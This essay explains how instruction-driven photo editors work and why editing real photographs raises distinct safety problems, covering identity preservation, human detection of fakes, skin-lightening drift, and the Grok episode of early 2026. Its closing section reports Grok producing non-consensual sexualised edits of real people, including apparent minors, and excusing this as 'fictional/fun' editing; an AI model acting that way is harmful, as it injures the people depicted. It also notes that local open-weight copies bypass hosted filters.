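# Why editing real photographs by text instruction raises different safety problems from generating images

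## How a text instruction changes a photograph

Instruction-driven editing means changing an existing picture by describing the change in ordinary language. For example, someone uploads a photograph of a woman in a red coat at a bus stop, types "change the red coat to blue", and a few seconds later gets back what looks like the same photograph with a blue coat. In their survey of the field, *Instruction-based Image Editing*, Zang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) similarly define the task as producing an edited image from a source image and a text instruction. They class colour changes as basic edits, along with adding or removing an object and replacing the background.

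In text-to-image generation, which is better known than editing, the user supplies only a written description and the software makes a picture from it. Many current products both generate and edit images, often with the same network, but editing also takes a photograph as input. That photograph often shows a real person (the subject), who may or may not be the person who uploaded it (the uploader). It is easiest to follow what the software does with the subject's picture when the request harms nobody, so this section uses the example of the woman at the bus stop.

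### A new picture each time

Image generators draw their output at random from a range of possible pictures. Written as a formula, a text-to-image model samples a picture $y$ from

$$p(y \mid \text{text}),$$

where the bar means "given". The expression stands for a probability distribution over all possible pictures, high for the ones that fit the text and close to zero for the rest. A great many pictures fit "a woman in a red coat at a bus stop". She can be twenty or seventy, the street can be in Oslo or Lima, and each run produces another one. Unless the prompt names someone famous, the woman is nobody in particular.

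An editor samples from

$$p(y \mid \text{photograph}, \text{text}).$$

Conditioning on the photograph as well as the instruction greatly narrows the range of likely outputs. Pictures of other women at other bus stops now have almost no probability, however well they fit the words. The likely outputs look like this photograph with a blue coat, though two runs can give different shades of blue. *SPIN* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) writes the editor as $y = G(x, c; \omega)$, where $x$ is the photograph, $c$ is the instruction and $\omega$ is the randomness of the draw.

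An instruction-driven editor normally makes a whole new picture, which matches the original nearly everywhere if the model is good. Nothing in the formula keeps any part of the photograph fixed. By contrast, when a person recolours a coat by hand in Photoshop, they select the coat, and every pixel outside the selection keeps its exact value.

### Where the instruction format came from

Earlier text-driven editors mostly needed a description of the finished picture. To recolour a coat, the user had to write, for example, "a woman in a blue coat at a bus stop", and some methods also needed a hand-drawn mask over the coat or separate training for each photograph. The survey *Diffusion Model-Based Image Editing* (2024) describes InstructPix2Pix as the first system to learn editing from human instructions, so the user can just write "Remove the hat".

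The obstacle had been a lack of data, because nobody had hundreds of thousands of before-and-after pairs of photographs with the instruction for each edit. In *InstructPix2Pix*, Brooks, Holynski and Efros (2022) used other models to make this data. They took 700 captions of real images and, for each one, wrote an edit instruction and a new caption describing the image after the edit. They then fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on these handwritten examples and used it to generate more than 450,000 further sets of caption, instruction and new caption.

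Next, Stable Diffusion, an open text-to-image model, turned each pair of captions into a pair of images. Two nearly identical prompts, such as one for a cat and one for a black cat, can produce entirely different cats. The team therefore used a technique called Prompt-to-Prompt, which reuses some of the model's internal attention weights from the first image when generating the second, so that the layout carries over. They generated 100 candidate pairs for each pair of captions and filtered them with an automatic measure of whether the change in the image matched the change in the wording.

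The resulting editor worked on real photographs even though its training data included no real before-and-after pairs. Its training also explains some of its mistakes. The model learned from examples what usually stays the same when an instruction mentions something else, and it has no explicit rule that changing a coat must leave the face unchanged.

### From pixels to latent and back

InstructPix2Pix is a latent diffusion model, a design still common among open editors. It edits the coat in four stages.

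**Encoding.** A network called the encoder compresses the photograph into a latent, a much smaller grid of numbers from which a second network, the decoder, can rebuild roughly the same picture. Stable Diffusion, on which InstructPix2Pix builds, turns a photograph of 512 by 512 pixels into a grid of 64 by 64 cells with four numbers in each, one forty-eighth as many numbers as in the original. If the woman stands far enough away that her face is 40 pixels wide, it spans about five cells. Some protective perturbations, small pixel changes that a person makes to a photograph before posting it, act on the encoder.

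**Adding noise.** During training, the software takes the latent $z_0$ of the "after" picture and mixes it with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\epsilon.$$

As the step number $t$ rises, $\alpha_t$ falls towards zero and the picture drowns. The network then has to predict the noise from four inputs: the noisy latent, the step number, the latent of the "before" photograph and the text of the instruction. Training minimises the squared error of that prediction,

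$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\, t,\, \mathcal{E}(c_I),\, c_T)\rVert^2\right],$$

where $\mathcal{E}(c_I)$ is the encoded photograph and $c_T$ the instruction. Predicting the noise amounts to predicting the picture, since taking one away from the mixture leaves the other. The photograph enters in a very plain way: Brooks and colleagues stack its latent on top of the noisy one as extra input channels, so that the network has the original content of each spot to hand while it works on that spot.

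**Removing noise.** To make an actual edit, the editor starts from a latent of pure noise and runs the process backwards, predicting the noise, taking some of it out and repeating. Gu and colleagues cite earlier work on InstructPix2Pix in which the early steps mainly settled the overall layout and the later ones refined local attributes and detail. At each step the network makes three predictions, which the editor combines:

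$$\tilde{e} = e(\varnothing,\varnothing) + s_I\,[e(c_I,\varnothing) - e(\varnothing,\varnothing)] + s_T\,[e(c_I,c_T) - e(c_I,\varnothing)].$$

The symbol $\varnothing$ means that the network gets a blank in place of the photograph or the instruction. The first bracket is therefore the pull of the photograph, and the second is what the instruction adds once the photograph is in place. The two multipliers, called guidance scales, set how hard each one pulls. (The network can cope with blanks because the team withheld the photograph in 5% of training examples, the instruction in another 5% and both in a further 5%.)

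Raising $s_T$ makes the coat a stronger blue but also makes unintended changes elsewhere more likely. Raising $s_I$ keeps the output closer to the original, and if it is set high enough, the coat may stay red. Brooks and colleagues measured this trade-off and found that the more closely the output matches the requested edit, the less it resembles the input. They usually got the best results with $s_I$ between 1 and 1.5 and $s_T$ between 5 and 10, and they adjusted both by hand for individual pictures.

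The decoder turns the finished latent into pixels, producing every pixel in the image, including those for things the uploader never mentioned, such as the pavement, the sky and the timetable on the bus stop. The latent doesn't contain the file's metadata, such as the date and the camera model, so the metadata is lost unless the surrounding software copies it across.

### What stays, what changes and what drifts

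If the edit goes well, the editor redraws the woman's face, her pose, the street and the light to look the same as before. The coat turns blue but keeps its folds and shadows. A good editor also changes whatever depends on the coat, such as its reflection in a wet pavement. Brooks and colleagues saw similar effects in a landscape, where adding boats also put ripples on the water, and adding a new skyline also added its reflection in the lake.

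The same freedom allows changes that nobody asked for. The failures that Brooks and colleagues illustrate include edits that alter far too much of the image and edits that miss the object in the instruction. In the bus-stop picture, the woman's red handbag might turn blue along with the coat, or the wall behind her might take on a bluish tint. A changed handbag is easy to spot, but gibberish in the timetable's small print or a slightly narrower jaw is much harder to notice, particularly for someone who has never met her. Small errors can also accumulate over a long session because each edit normally starts from the output of the previous one.

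Drift can also follow biases in the training data. When Brooks and colleagues asked their model to turn the people in a picture into flight attendants, and then into doctors, the results reproduced the training data's link between profession and gender. Changing a coat's colour probably triggers little of this bias, but an instruction about a person's job or status may trigger a good deal, and the editor then changes something about the person that the uploader did not ask for.

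### The editors of late 2026

InstructPix2Pix is now four years old and is used mostly as a test subject in research. Developers have since moved towards unified multimodal models, which are single networks that interpret, generate and edit images. OpenAI made this switch in March 2025. Its earlier image generator, DALL·E, was a diffusion model, whereas OpenAI (2025) described the image generator in GPT-4o as an autoregressive model built into ChatGPT. The company listed the ability to take in images and return modified versions among the new capabilities that posed new risks.

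An autoregressive model produces a picture piece by piece, much as a language model produces text word by word. Each piece depends on everything before it, so an edit is a long product of small predictions:

$$p(y \mid \text{photograph}, \text{text}) = \prod_i p(y_i \mid \text{photograph}, \text{text}, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}).$$

InstructPix2Pix samples from the same distribution, shown on the left, but by a different method. Many recent models combine the two methods, and *Illuminating Unified Multimodal Model for Free-form Interleaved Text-Image Generation* (2026) sorts the field into diffusion, autoregressive and combined designs.

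Not all models still use the classic encoder. Unified models have tended to represent an image in two forms, one set of numbers for its meaning (woman, coat, bus stop) and a separate latent for its appearance. *UniSpace* (2026) replaces both with one shared representation for understanding, generation and editing. It still has an encoder and a decoder, so the output pixels are new.

Commercial developers publish much less about how their editors work, and the four stages above fit those products only in outline, but the products do share the single-network approach. Google DeepMind's *Nano Banana* page describes its image generation and editing models as built on Gemini, the company's general-purpose model. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a single model in Alibaba's Qwen series that handles both generation and precise editing "without pipeline switching". OpenAI, whose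 latest release dates from 4 November 2026, reports in *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) that people create 4 billion images of every kind a week with its products.

In October 2026, shortly before Images 2.6 came out, *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported tests of 58 editing approaches, including Google's Nano Banana series and open models such as Qwen-Image and HunyuanImage. The best performer, GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst, got 56.6% of the tasks right. The tasks were difficult because the model had to work out something the instruction left unstated, such as how a scene will look some time later or what a visual puzzle's rule implies. Recent models already did well at keeping the appearance of the original and producing a plausible picture. Their main weakness was reasoning, which a simple edit such as turning a coat blue hardly requires. The more recent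 open models had also closed much of the gap between earlier open models and the commercial leaders, although the commercial ones generally stayed ahead.

### Hosted systems and models at home

Most people use the model through an editing system, the deployed product that combines the model with its interface and filters. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes one in some detail, and the coat request would pass through that system as follows.

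Before anything reaches the image model, a language model checks the request against OpenAI's policies and can refuse it. A second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, then checks the text and the uploaded photograph. Part of this check considers the two together, because the meaning of an instruction such as "add bloodstains" depends on whether the image is a film poster or a photograph of a neighbour. If the input passes, the image model makes the edit, and the safety model checks the result before the user sees it. The photograph of the woman in her blue coat should pass all these checks without the uploader noticing them.

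All these filters run on the company's servers, outside the image model. The company can tighten them quickly, and it can close the account of someone who keeps testing them.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone with a suitable graphics card can download them and run the editor at home. No company sees the original photograph or the edited picture. Users who want filters have to install them, and can later remove them. The developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

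Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, compared a hosted image editor with a local copy of basically the same model. Alibaba offers a Qwen image editor as a hosted service and also publishes the underlying model's weights. The researchers paired each of 660 images, half of them unsafe (violent or sexual, for example), with nine instructions, three of which asked for something harmful. The local copy returned an edited image for all 5,940 requests. The hosted service blocked 6.8% of them, always with an unexplained error message rather than an explicit refusal.

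The service's refusals therefore came from the wrapper, since the weights alone produced no refusals. But 6.8% is a low refusal rate, given that a third of the instructions were harmful by design. The operator of a hosted system can add filters but still has to decide how strict to make them. The researchers counted only whether a picture came back, not what it showed, so some of the local model's 5,940 edits may have been failures or harmless.

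## What an uploaded photograph supplies that a text prompt does not

Turning a coat blue harms nobody, but the editor would process the photograph in the same way for a cruel instruction from someone the woman has never met. The argument that editing needs safety work of its own, separate from the work on text-to-image generation, turns on what the photograph adds to such a request. It has five premises:

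1. The photograph identifies one particular person, who need not be famous or appear in the model's training data.
2. The output keeps that person's face and true surroundings, so people believe it.
3. Whether the request is harmful depends on the subject's consent, which neither the text nor the pixels show.
4. The output competes with an authentic original, the photograph it came from.
5. Whoever posts the photograph can alter it beforehand so that editing fails. Text-only generation offers no such defence, because there is no photograph to protect.

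Much of the argument depends on the claims about identity and belief. Consent would matter far less if the output resembled nobody, and an edit that fooled no one would hardly compete with the original. Both claims are empirical. The evidence for the first is good, but the second needs some revision.

### Pointing at someone without a name

A text prompt can depict a real person only if the model has already learned what that person looks like. This can work for film stars. In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025) suggest that OpenAI's DALL·E may have learned celebrities' faces from the many captioned pictures of them on the internet. It doesn't work for a stranger at a bus stop, because the model hasn't learned what she looks like. Describing her wouldn't help much, because people are rather bad at putting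 faces into words, and the image would show a different woman of about the same age with similar hair.

An uploaded photograph supplies a person's likeness even if the editing model has never seen that person before. Some of the clearest evidence comes from a study with a different aim. *Localize, Don't Beautify* (Ilyosbekov, 2026) tested five commercial editing configurations on previews of cosmetic surgery. To avoid showing real people, it used faces from a random face generator, which the editors are very unlikely to have seen in training. The editors still kept the faces recognisable by the standard measure, so they must have taken the likeness from the uploaded picture.

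Kramer and colleagues wanted synthetic pictures of 100 celebrities, but ChatGPT refused when they asked for a celebrity by name. It usually complied when they instead uploaded a photograph of each celebrity and asked for a new picture of the person shown, without giving a name. It still refused for a few people, such as Tom Hanks, apparently because it recognised the face. Refusals that depend on recognising a famous name or face cannot protect private individuals.

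An uploaded photograph can single out anyone who has been photographed, not only the people whose likeness a model learned in training, as with a text prompt. Many uploads, however, show only a dog, a sofa or the uploader.

### Measuring whether the face survives

Identity preservation means how closely the person in the output still looks like the person in the input. Researchers usually measure it with ArcFace, a face-recognition network that turns a picture of a face into an embedding, a list of 512 numbers. As *Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) explains, the network's design makes embeddings of the same person cluster tightly and keeps different people apart. The score for two faces is the cosine similarity of their embeddings $u$ and $v$:

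$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

It equals 1 when the two lists point in exactly the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Suppose that embeddings had three numbers instead of 512, and that the woman's face had the embedding (2, 1, 2) in the original photograph and (2, 2, 1) after the coat edit. Multiplying the two embeddings entry by entry and adding the products gives 4 + 2 + 2 = 8. Each embedding has a vector length of √(2² + 1² + 2²) = 3, so the similarity is 8/(3 × 3), or about 0.89. Another woman in the queue has the embedding (1, 2, −2), so her similarity to the original face is (2 + 2 − 4)/9 = 0.

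No fixed similarity score separates the same person from a different one. Ilyosbekov uses 0.6 as a rough reference line and warns that proper thresholds depend on the software and on how many false matches are acceptable. When asked to change the face itself, with a facelift-style edit to the jaw and neck, Nano Banana 2.1, Seedream 5.0 Pro and both versions of GPT Image 2.6 still produced faces with median similarities between 0.80 and 0.87, well above that line.

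FLUX 3 got the top score in that test, 0.96, but it had mostly returned near-copies of the input. An editor that changes nothing preserves identity perfectly, so the score means little without a check that the edit happened. *LaTo* (2025) builds this check into the score. It uses a vision-language model to estimate how much the picture should change, measures how much it did change, and subtracts the square of the relative mismatch from the ArcFace score. If the expected change is 0.5 and the actual change is 0.1, the penalty is (0.4/0.5)² = 0.64, and a near-copy that scored 0.95 drops to 0.31. In a user study, plain ArcFace scores disagreed with people's preferences 46% of the time, little better than chance, while the corrected score disagreed 7% of the time.

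Ren, Zhang and Xia (2026), in *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models*, set a harder test, with about 300 people. For each person they averaged the embeddings of several photographs and compared every output with that average. Even a genuine photograph of the person would fall short of 1 on this scale, so the results are not comparable with Ilyosbekov's. The researchers work for Phota Labs, which sells an add-on for keeping faces stable, and they have a commercial interest in showing that ordinary models fall short. These are their mean similarities for two such models without the add-on:

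| Model | New picture made from a reference photograph | Edited photograph | Start of an editing sequence | After four edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

Similarity was lower for small faces. For GPT-Image-2, it was about 0.71 when the face filled at least a fifth of the picture's height and 0.56 when it filled less than a tenth. The woman at the bus stop stands well back from the camera, which puts her near the low end of that range.

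Averages also understate what a determined uploader can get. Someone restoring a family portrait cares about the typical result, but someone who wants a convincing fake can run the edit ten times and keep the best output. Ren and colleagues therefore report a match rate, the share of outputs that reach a given threshold. For example, if four outputs score 0.55, 0.62, 0.71 and 0.80, their mean is 0.67, and the match rate is 75% at a threshold of 0.6 and 50% at 0.7.

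ArcFace can also miss details that a person's friends would notice. In a separate preference study, Ren and colleagues used only raters who knew the subject or were the subject, because a stranger with one reference photograph may overlook the small features that distinguish a face.

### Why developers want faithful faces

In *I'm happy even though it's not real* (2026), a study of people editing their own photographs with AI, participants found changes to faces and bodies unacceptable and rated edits to faces lowest. One man asked the software to take his hand out of his pocket in a ten-year-old photograph. The result convinced him at first glance, but when he looked closely, he felt that the hands were not his.

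People also feature in a large share of the edits users request. *Understanding Generative AI Capabilities in Everyday Image Editing Tasks* covers 82,976 editing requests posted on Reddit over about twelve years, and 53.5% of them concerned people, their bodies or their clothes. Another Reddit collection, *REALEDIT* (2025), has more than 57,000 examples of edits by human volunteers. The paper used them to retrain InstructPix2Pix. It also replaced the model's decoder with one trained on more pictures of people, so that the people in users' photographs would keep their identities.

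Developers can do little to make editing safer by making it worse at preserving faces. An editor that scrambled every face would be useless for most deepfakes, but also for removing a passer-by from a wedding photograph.

### Do people believe edits more than generated pictures?

The premise is that people believe an edited photograph because it stays close to the real person and place. The similarity scores broadly support that closeness for the face. If the closeness is also why people believe the image, viewers should find an edited photograph harder to identify as fake than a picture generated from a text prompt alone.

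*How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2024 Microsoft online quiz in which about 12,500 people made 287,000 judgements on whether a picture was real. They were right 62% of the time overall, but less than 50% of the time for inpaintings, which are real photographs in which a model has replaced one object or area. Roca and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the mostly real pixels in such pictures. However, people also scored below 50% on faces generated by an older kind of network called a GAN, and those images contain no real pixels. Roca and colleagues also warn that they did not balance easy and hard images across generators, so the results can't be used to rank the generators.

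*Attention Capture Is Not Detection* (Deng, 2026) describes a smaller experiment on why people miss edits. It used webcams to track the gaze of 59 people while they judged whether AI had modified a photograph. In each edited picture, an AI model had replaced one object with something plausible (a cat where a dog had been) or absurd (a toaster instead). Participants judged 841 of the 1,704 edited pictures correctly, just under half. Their gaze landed on the edited area in 1,381 cases, so at least 540 times a participant looked at the edit and still judged the photograph unmodified. Larger edits drew more of people's gaze, but whether people recognised an edit depended mainly on how plausible it was. An absurd replacement roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer. Webcam tracking is imprecise, and the study tested objects, not faces. Still, someone who fabricates a compromising photograph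 will normally choose a plausible change.

*AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu, 2026) tests most directly whether authentic surroundings help a fake pass. Older diffusion models had inpainted part of each photograph and slightly altered the rest, because the decoder redraws the whole picture. The researchers then restored the original pixels everywhere outside the inpainted area, leaving the fake content unchanged. In a study with 153 people, accuracy was 63.8% on the ordinary inpaintings and 56.2% on the versions with restored surroundings. Real surroundings therefore help a fake pass, by about eight percentage points in this experiment.

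An instruction-driven editor redraws the whole picture and so loses this advantage, but the uploader can easily recover it. Ilyosbekov, for a legitimate purpose, cut the edited jaw or nose out of the editor's output and blended it into the original picture, which left every pixel outside the blended area identical to the input. This method needs no access to the model, and it worked with all five editors.

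Fully generated images have become harder to tell from real photographs. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), participants still identified 76% of generated images correctly. At the end of that year, *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) reported that 165 people were 54% accurate at telling Midjourney images from real photographs, although the test deliberately used difficult cases. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) tested 136 people on photographs of the kind used as evidence in small disputes, such as dented cars and spoiled food, and on versions that six text-to-image models generated from written descriptions. Overall accuracy was 64.8%, but on images from the two strongest generators, Gemini-3-Pro-Image and Flux-2-Max, it was 48.5% and 51.0%, which is indistinguishable from guessing.

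These studies used different pictures and asked different questions, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. But they largely refute the idea that edits are believable and generated pictures are not, which may have been true of the generators of a couple of years ago. When people can only guess whether a fully generated picture is real, an edited photograph can hardly fool them more often.

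### Whom people believe it about

An uploaded photograph of a person shows someone who exists, so viewers who believe an edited version of it believe something about that person. A generated picture of a woman at a bus stop can convince everyone who sees it without harming anyone, because the woman doesn't exist.

Kramer and colleagues come closest to testing this. In their first experiment, 110 viewers told ChatGPT's pictures of fictional people from real photographs with 43% accuracy, which is worse than chance because they took most of the fakes for real. In the second, 115 viewers saw the celebrity pictures, each labelled with the person's name, and scored 52%. Knowing the face didn't help viewers spot fakes, even though they could compare the picture with memory. Using their model, the researchers estimated that viewers who knew a face very well would catch 29% of the fakes and viewers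 who barely knew it would catch 34%. Familiarity did help viewers accept genuine photographs (79% against 59%), so they seem to have leaned towards answering "real" whenever the picture looked like the person.

In a further experiment, viewers saw two photographs labelled as real beside the picture in question, and their accuracy rose to 58%. The gain was modest, even with more help than people usually get online, where nobody confirms that the comparison pictures are real.

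These celebrity pictures were new images in a changed pose, and ChatGPT had copied details such as the background from the photograph. An edit of one existing photograph can keep even more true details. Someone who doubts a fabricated picture of the woman at the bus stop can check that the bus stop exists. Her friends may recognise the handbag, and a colleague may remember that she was in that street that day. All of this would make the fake more believable. The experiments gave viewers only a picture and two answers to choose from, so they can't show how much such checking adds in practice.

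Some harms also depend more than others on viewers believing the picture is real. A faked picture of an employee at a rowdy demonstration harms the employee only if the employer believes it. A nudified picture can humiliate the woman it shows even when everyone who sees it knows it is fake, as long as it looks like her.

### Changes to the face that nobody requested

An edited portrait seldom keeps exactly the face in the uploaded photograph, and the differences are not random. In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026) used 84 portraits, one for each combination of seven racial groups, two genders and six age bands. They applied 20 instructions to each portrait with three open-weight editors, FLUX.2-dev, Step1X-Edit and Qwen-Image-Edit, producing 5,040 edited pictures. The instructions asked for the person to be shown as, for example, a senior executive, a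 cleaner or a wheelchair user, and none mentioned race, skin colour or gender.

Depending on the editor, 62–71% of outputs showed lighter skin than the original. The figure was 72–75% for portraits of Indian and Black people and 44% for portraits of White people. The person's apparent race changed in 14% of edits of Indian portraits and 1% of edits of White portraits.

Two vision-language models supplied those scores, and human raters saw a weaker effect. On a scale where 3 means no change in skin tone and higher numbers mean lightening, the models' averages for a sample of 500 pictures ran from 3.46 to 3.64, depending on the editor. The human averages for the same pictures were all close to 3.2, so the headline percentages are probably too high. The gap between racial groups also appeared in the human ratings. Because the study used only twelve portraits per group and instructions that invite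 stereotypes, it is better evidence that the bias exists than of how often ordinary users encounter it.

The commercial editors in Ilyosbekov's test showed a different tendency, which he calls generic beautification. They smoothed skin, whitened teeth and slightly enlarged eyes. When asked to change only the jaw and neck, they could also smooth the forehead and the skin around the eyes, which tends to make a person look younger. This happened even though every request included an instruction to avoid beauty filters, airbrushing and wrinkle removal.

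Two remedies for unrequested changes to a person's appearance have some support. Seo and colleagues began each instruction with a description of the person's visible features, such as skin tone, nose and hair. With FLUX.2-dev, this lowered the race-change score, on a scale of 1 to 5, by 1.48 points for portraits of Black people and by 0.06 for portraits of White people. It also weakened the requested edits, and it leaves the work of adding descriptions to the users the editor works worst for. The second remedy, pasting the edited region back onto the original photograph, better preserves everything outside that region. In Ilyosbekov's test, it cut the median colour change in the part of the face that should have stayed the same from 3.14 units to 0.04. It can't correct anything inside the region, so it doesn't help when the instruction concerns the whole face.

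Because of drift, the output keeps the person's face only approximately, and less closely for some people than for others. A consenting user who wanted a new background and got lighter skin has reason to complain. Drift probably does little to protect the target of an abusive edit. The viewers tested by Kramer and colleagues didn't reject fakes of faces they knew well, and the drift that these studies describe still leaves a plausible picture that a stranger has no reason to question.

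### Manual retouching

People altered photographs of one another long before this software existed. The Reddit requests go back to 2013. The most common kind asks a volunteer to delete something, often a person, as in "Please remove the 3rd girl from the left in light blue!" That girl presumably had no say. A skilled retoucher with bad intentions could always put a real face into a false scene, keep the original street in the background and publish the result against the subject's will.

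Instruction-driven editing differs from manual retouching in degree, but the difference is large. *MIRAGE* (Nasery, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes the change as less effort, a lower barrier to entry and a much larger scale. The Reddit collection holds 305,806 finished edits from twelve years, while OpenAI now counts four billion images a week. However, OpenAI's figure includes pictures generated from text, and the Reddit collection covers only part of one website. Sexualised edits could not have spread as they did in the Grok episode if each one had needed an hour of skilled work.

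Automation also removed the need to involve another person. Someone who couldn't use Photoshop used to have to show the photograph to someone who could, and that person might ask who the woman was, or refuse. Filters now do this screening in hosted editing systems, but nothing does it when someone runs an open-weight model at home.

The comparison with text-to-image generation still holds, because the retoucher also starts from a photograph. The objection shows that the wrong is old and comes from using a picture of a real person.

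### Other ways of supplying a face

A more serious objection is that other techniques also start from photographs. In reference-conditioned generation, the user supplies one or more pictures of a person and asks for an entirely new scene. Ren and colleagues also describe an older route, in which the user trains the model on one person. DreamBooth fine-tunes the model on that person's photographs and links the person to a unique identifier in the prompt. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) does much the same with less computation.

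Most of the argument for treating editing separately also applies to tools that make new pictures of a person from a supplied photograph. The photograph identifies a particular person, who need not be famous. That person's consent matters just as much, and the system still can't see whether they gave it. The defence of altering a photograph before posting it also carries over. *No Way To Steal My Face* (2026) describes a protective perturbation aimed at tools of this kind, such as IP-Adapter and InfiniteID. Editing has only a modest advantage in likeness. In Ren and colleagues' figures, GPT-Image-2 scored 0.68 when it edited a photograph and 0.64 when it made a new picture from a reference, while Nano Banana 2 scored 0.62 and 0.50.

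These methods lack the rest of the photograph. A newly generated scene usually contains no real street, and there is no single authentic picture that it replaces or contradicts. The premise about competition with an original therefore applies mainly to editing, as does the part of the premise about belief that concerns real surroundings. In other respects, this objection does show that editing and generation differ in degree rather than in kind. The sharper boundary is between requests that use photographs of a real person and requests that use only text, and editing is the most extreme case of the first kind.

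Fine-tuning a model on photographs of one person complicates the boundary between uploading a photograph and writing a text prompt. The user supplies the photographs once, for training. Each later request is only text containing a trigger word, so a filter that checks uploaded images would have nothing to examine. The request looks like ordinary text-to-image generation, but the resulting image shows a specific person.

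### One model for both tasks

Generating and editing raise different safety problems even though the leading models now do both with the same network, because the five premises concern the request rather than the model. The network receives only text when the user just types, but it also receives a photograph when the user uploads one, so the inputs differ in kind. A hosted system can always tell whether the user has uploaded a photograph, and it can apply different rules to each case.

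In the output, the difference between editing and generation is one of degree. "Change the red coat to blue" keeps the woman, the street and the light. For "Turn her to face the camera", the model must invent whatever parts of her face the photograph doesn't show, and Ren and colleagues saw more pronounced identity drift in such edits. "Put her on a beach" keeps little besides the woman, and the result is hard to distinguish from reference-conditioned generation. A user can send all three instructions to the same model with the same photograph, and the software has no set point at which editing ends and generation begins.

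## Documented abuse of photo editors

The best-documented abuse of an instruction-driven editor involved Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that is also available within the social network X. It took place on X around New Year 2026. Grok posted many of its edits as public replies, so journalists and researchers could collect and count them. Edits made in a private chat or on a home computer leave no public record, so the figures from this episode cover only the publicly visible part of the problem.

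### From a new button to a flood

Grok could edit photographs long before the scandal. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) gives the chronology. From about April 2025, users could ask for image edits through @Grok, the chatbot's account on X. In July, xAI introduced a new model whose edits kept faces closer to the original. On 23 and 24 December, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including pictures other people had posted.

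The same finding distinguishes three ways of using Grok that later reports often conflate. The first is the @Grok account, whose posts in public threads anyone can see. The second is a chat inside X, and the third is xAI's separate app and website, where the new button led. Pictures from the second and third stay private unless the user shares them.

xAI told the regulator that it began investigating non-consensual sexual images on 28 December. On the same day, the @Grok account posted an apology for a sexualised picture of two young girls. But the surge was still to come. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, an analysis for The New York Times, date it to 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok had posted 311,762 images in the previous nine days. In the nine days from 31 December to 8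 January it posted more than 4.4 million, about fourteen times as many.

Reuters' *Elon Musk’s Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women* (2026) counted 102 public requests in ten minutes on 2 January for Grok to show a photographed person in a bikini. Most of the targets were young women. Grok fully complied in at least 21 cases and partly in seven more. Most of the requests had disappeared from X within 90 minutes, so a count the next day would have missed them.

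Musk responded publicly that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. That put the blame on users, but the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Reuters that it had warned xAI in August 2025 that Grok's image generation was "essentially a nudification tool waiting to be weaponised".

X's first restriction limited image creation through the @Grok account to paying users. It came on 8 January according to The Times, and on 9 January according to The Independent. The number of images fell a good deal, but anyone with a subscription could still make abusive edits.

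On 14 January X went further, saying in an announcement quoted by the German broadcaster DW that it had taken technical measures to stop the Grok account from editing real people into revealing clothing, including for paying users. X also promised to block the generation of such images by location. According to AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026), the location block applied only where the images are illegal, and it wasn't immediately clear where that was.

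Musk described a different limit on the same day. WIRED's *Elon Musk’s Grok ‘Undressing’ Problem Isn’t Fixed* quotes him as saying that Grok, with adult content switched on, should allow upper-body nudity of "imaginary adult humans (not real ones)". He compared the standard to R-rated films and said it would vary with local law.

That rule can work for a text-only request that doesn't name someone famous, but it is much harder to apply to an uploaded image. A snapshot of a neighbour and a portrait from a random face generator can look equally real, and the software has no list of all living people to check them against. The only safe way to apply Musk's distinction to uploads is to treat every photorealistic person as real, and later tests showed that Grok did not do this.

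### Whether the blocks held

On the public @Grok account, the restrictions mostly worked. The European nonprofit AI Forensics had found that about half of Grok's images in late December showed people in minimal attire. Its *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) puts the share below 10% by 13–14 January. The share had therefore begun to fall by the time X announced the second block, so the announcement can't account for all of the drop. Conger and colleagues saw that Grok now largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

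AI Forensics reported that Grok's app and website, which people could use privately, could still produce far more explicit pictures than its account on X, including full nudity and sexual acts. On 19 January, AI Forensics was still finding Grok-made images of people it suspected were minors.

A week later, a CBS News reporter agreed to be the subject of a test. *X, Grok AI still allow users to digitally undress people without consent* (CBS News, 2026) reports that Grok edited the reporter's photo to show them in a transparent bikini, both in the free app and through the tool for verified users on X. X had named only the @Grok account in its promise. If CBS used the chat inside X, the company could have kept that promise while the same software still undressed people elsewhere on the site.

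The chatbot also told CBS that it treated the request as "fictional/fun image editing" because it did not know who was in the photograph. A chatbot's explanation of its own behaviour is poor evidence of how its filters work, and xAI may have written no such rule. But if Grok did apply the rule, it would undermine Musk's distinction between real and imaginary people, because every private person the software failed to recognise would count as imaginary.

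A reporter for The Verge tested Grok on pictures of himself, and it removed his clothes in the app, on the website and in the chat on X, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*. Any protection xAI had added by then may therefore have depended on the subject's apparent sex.

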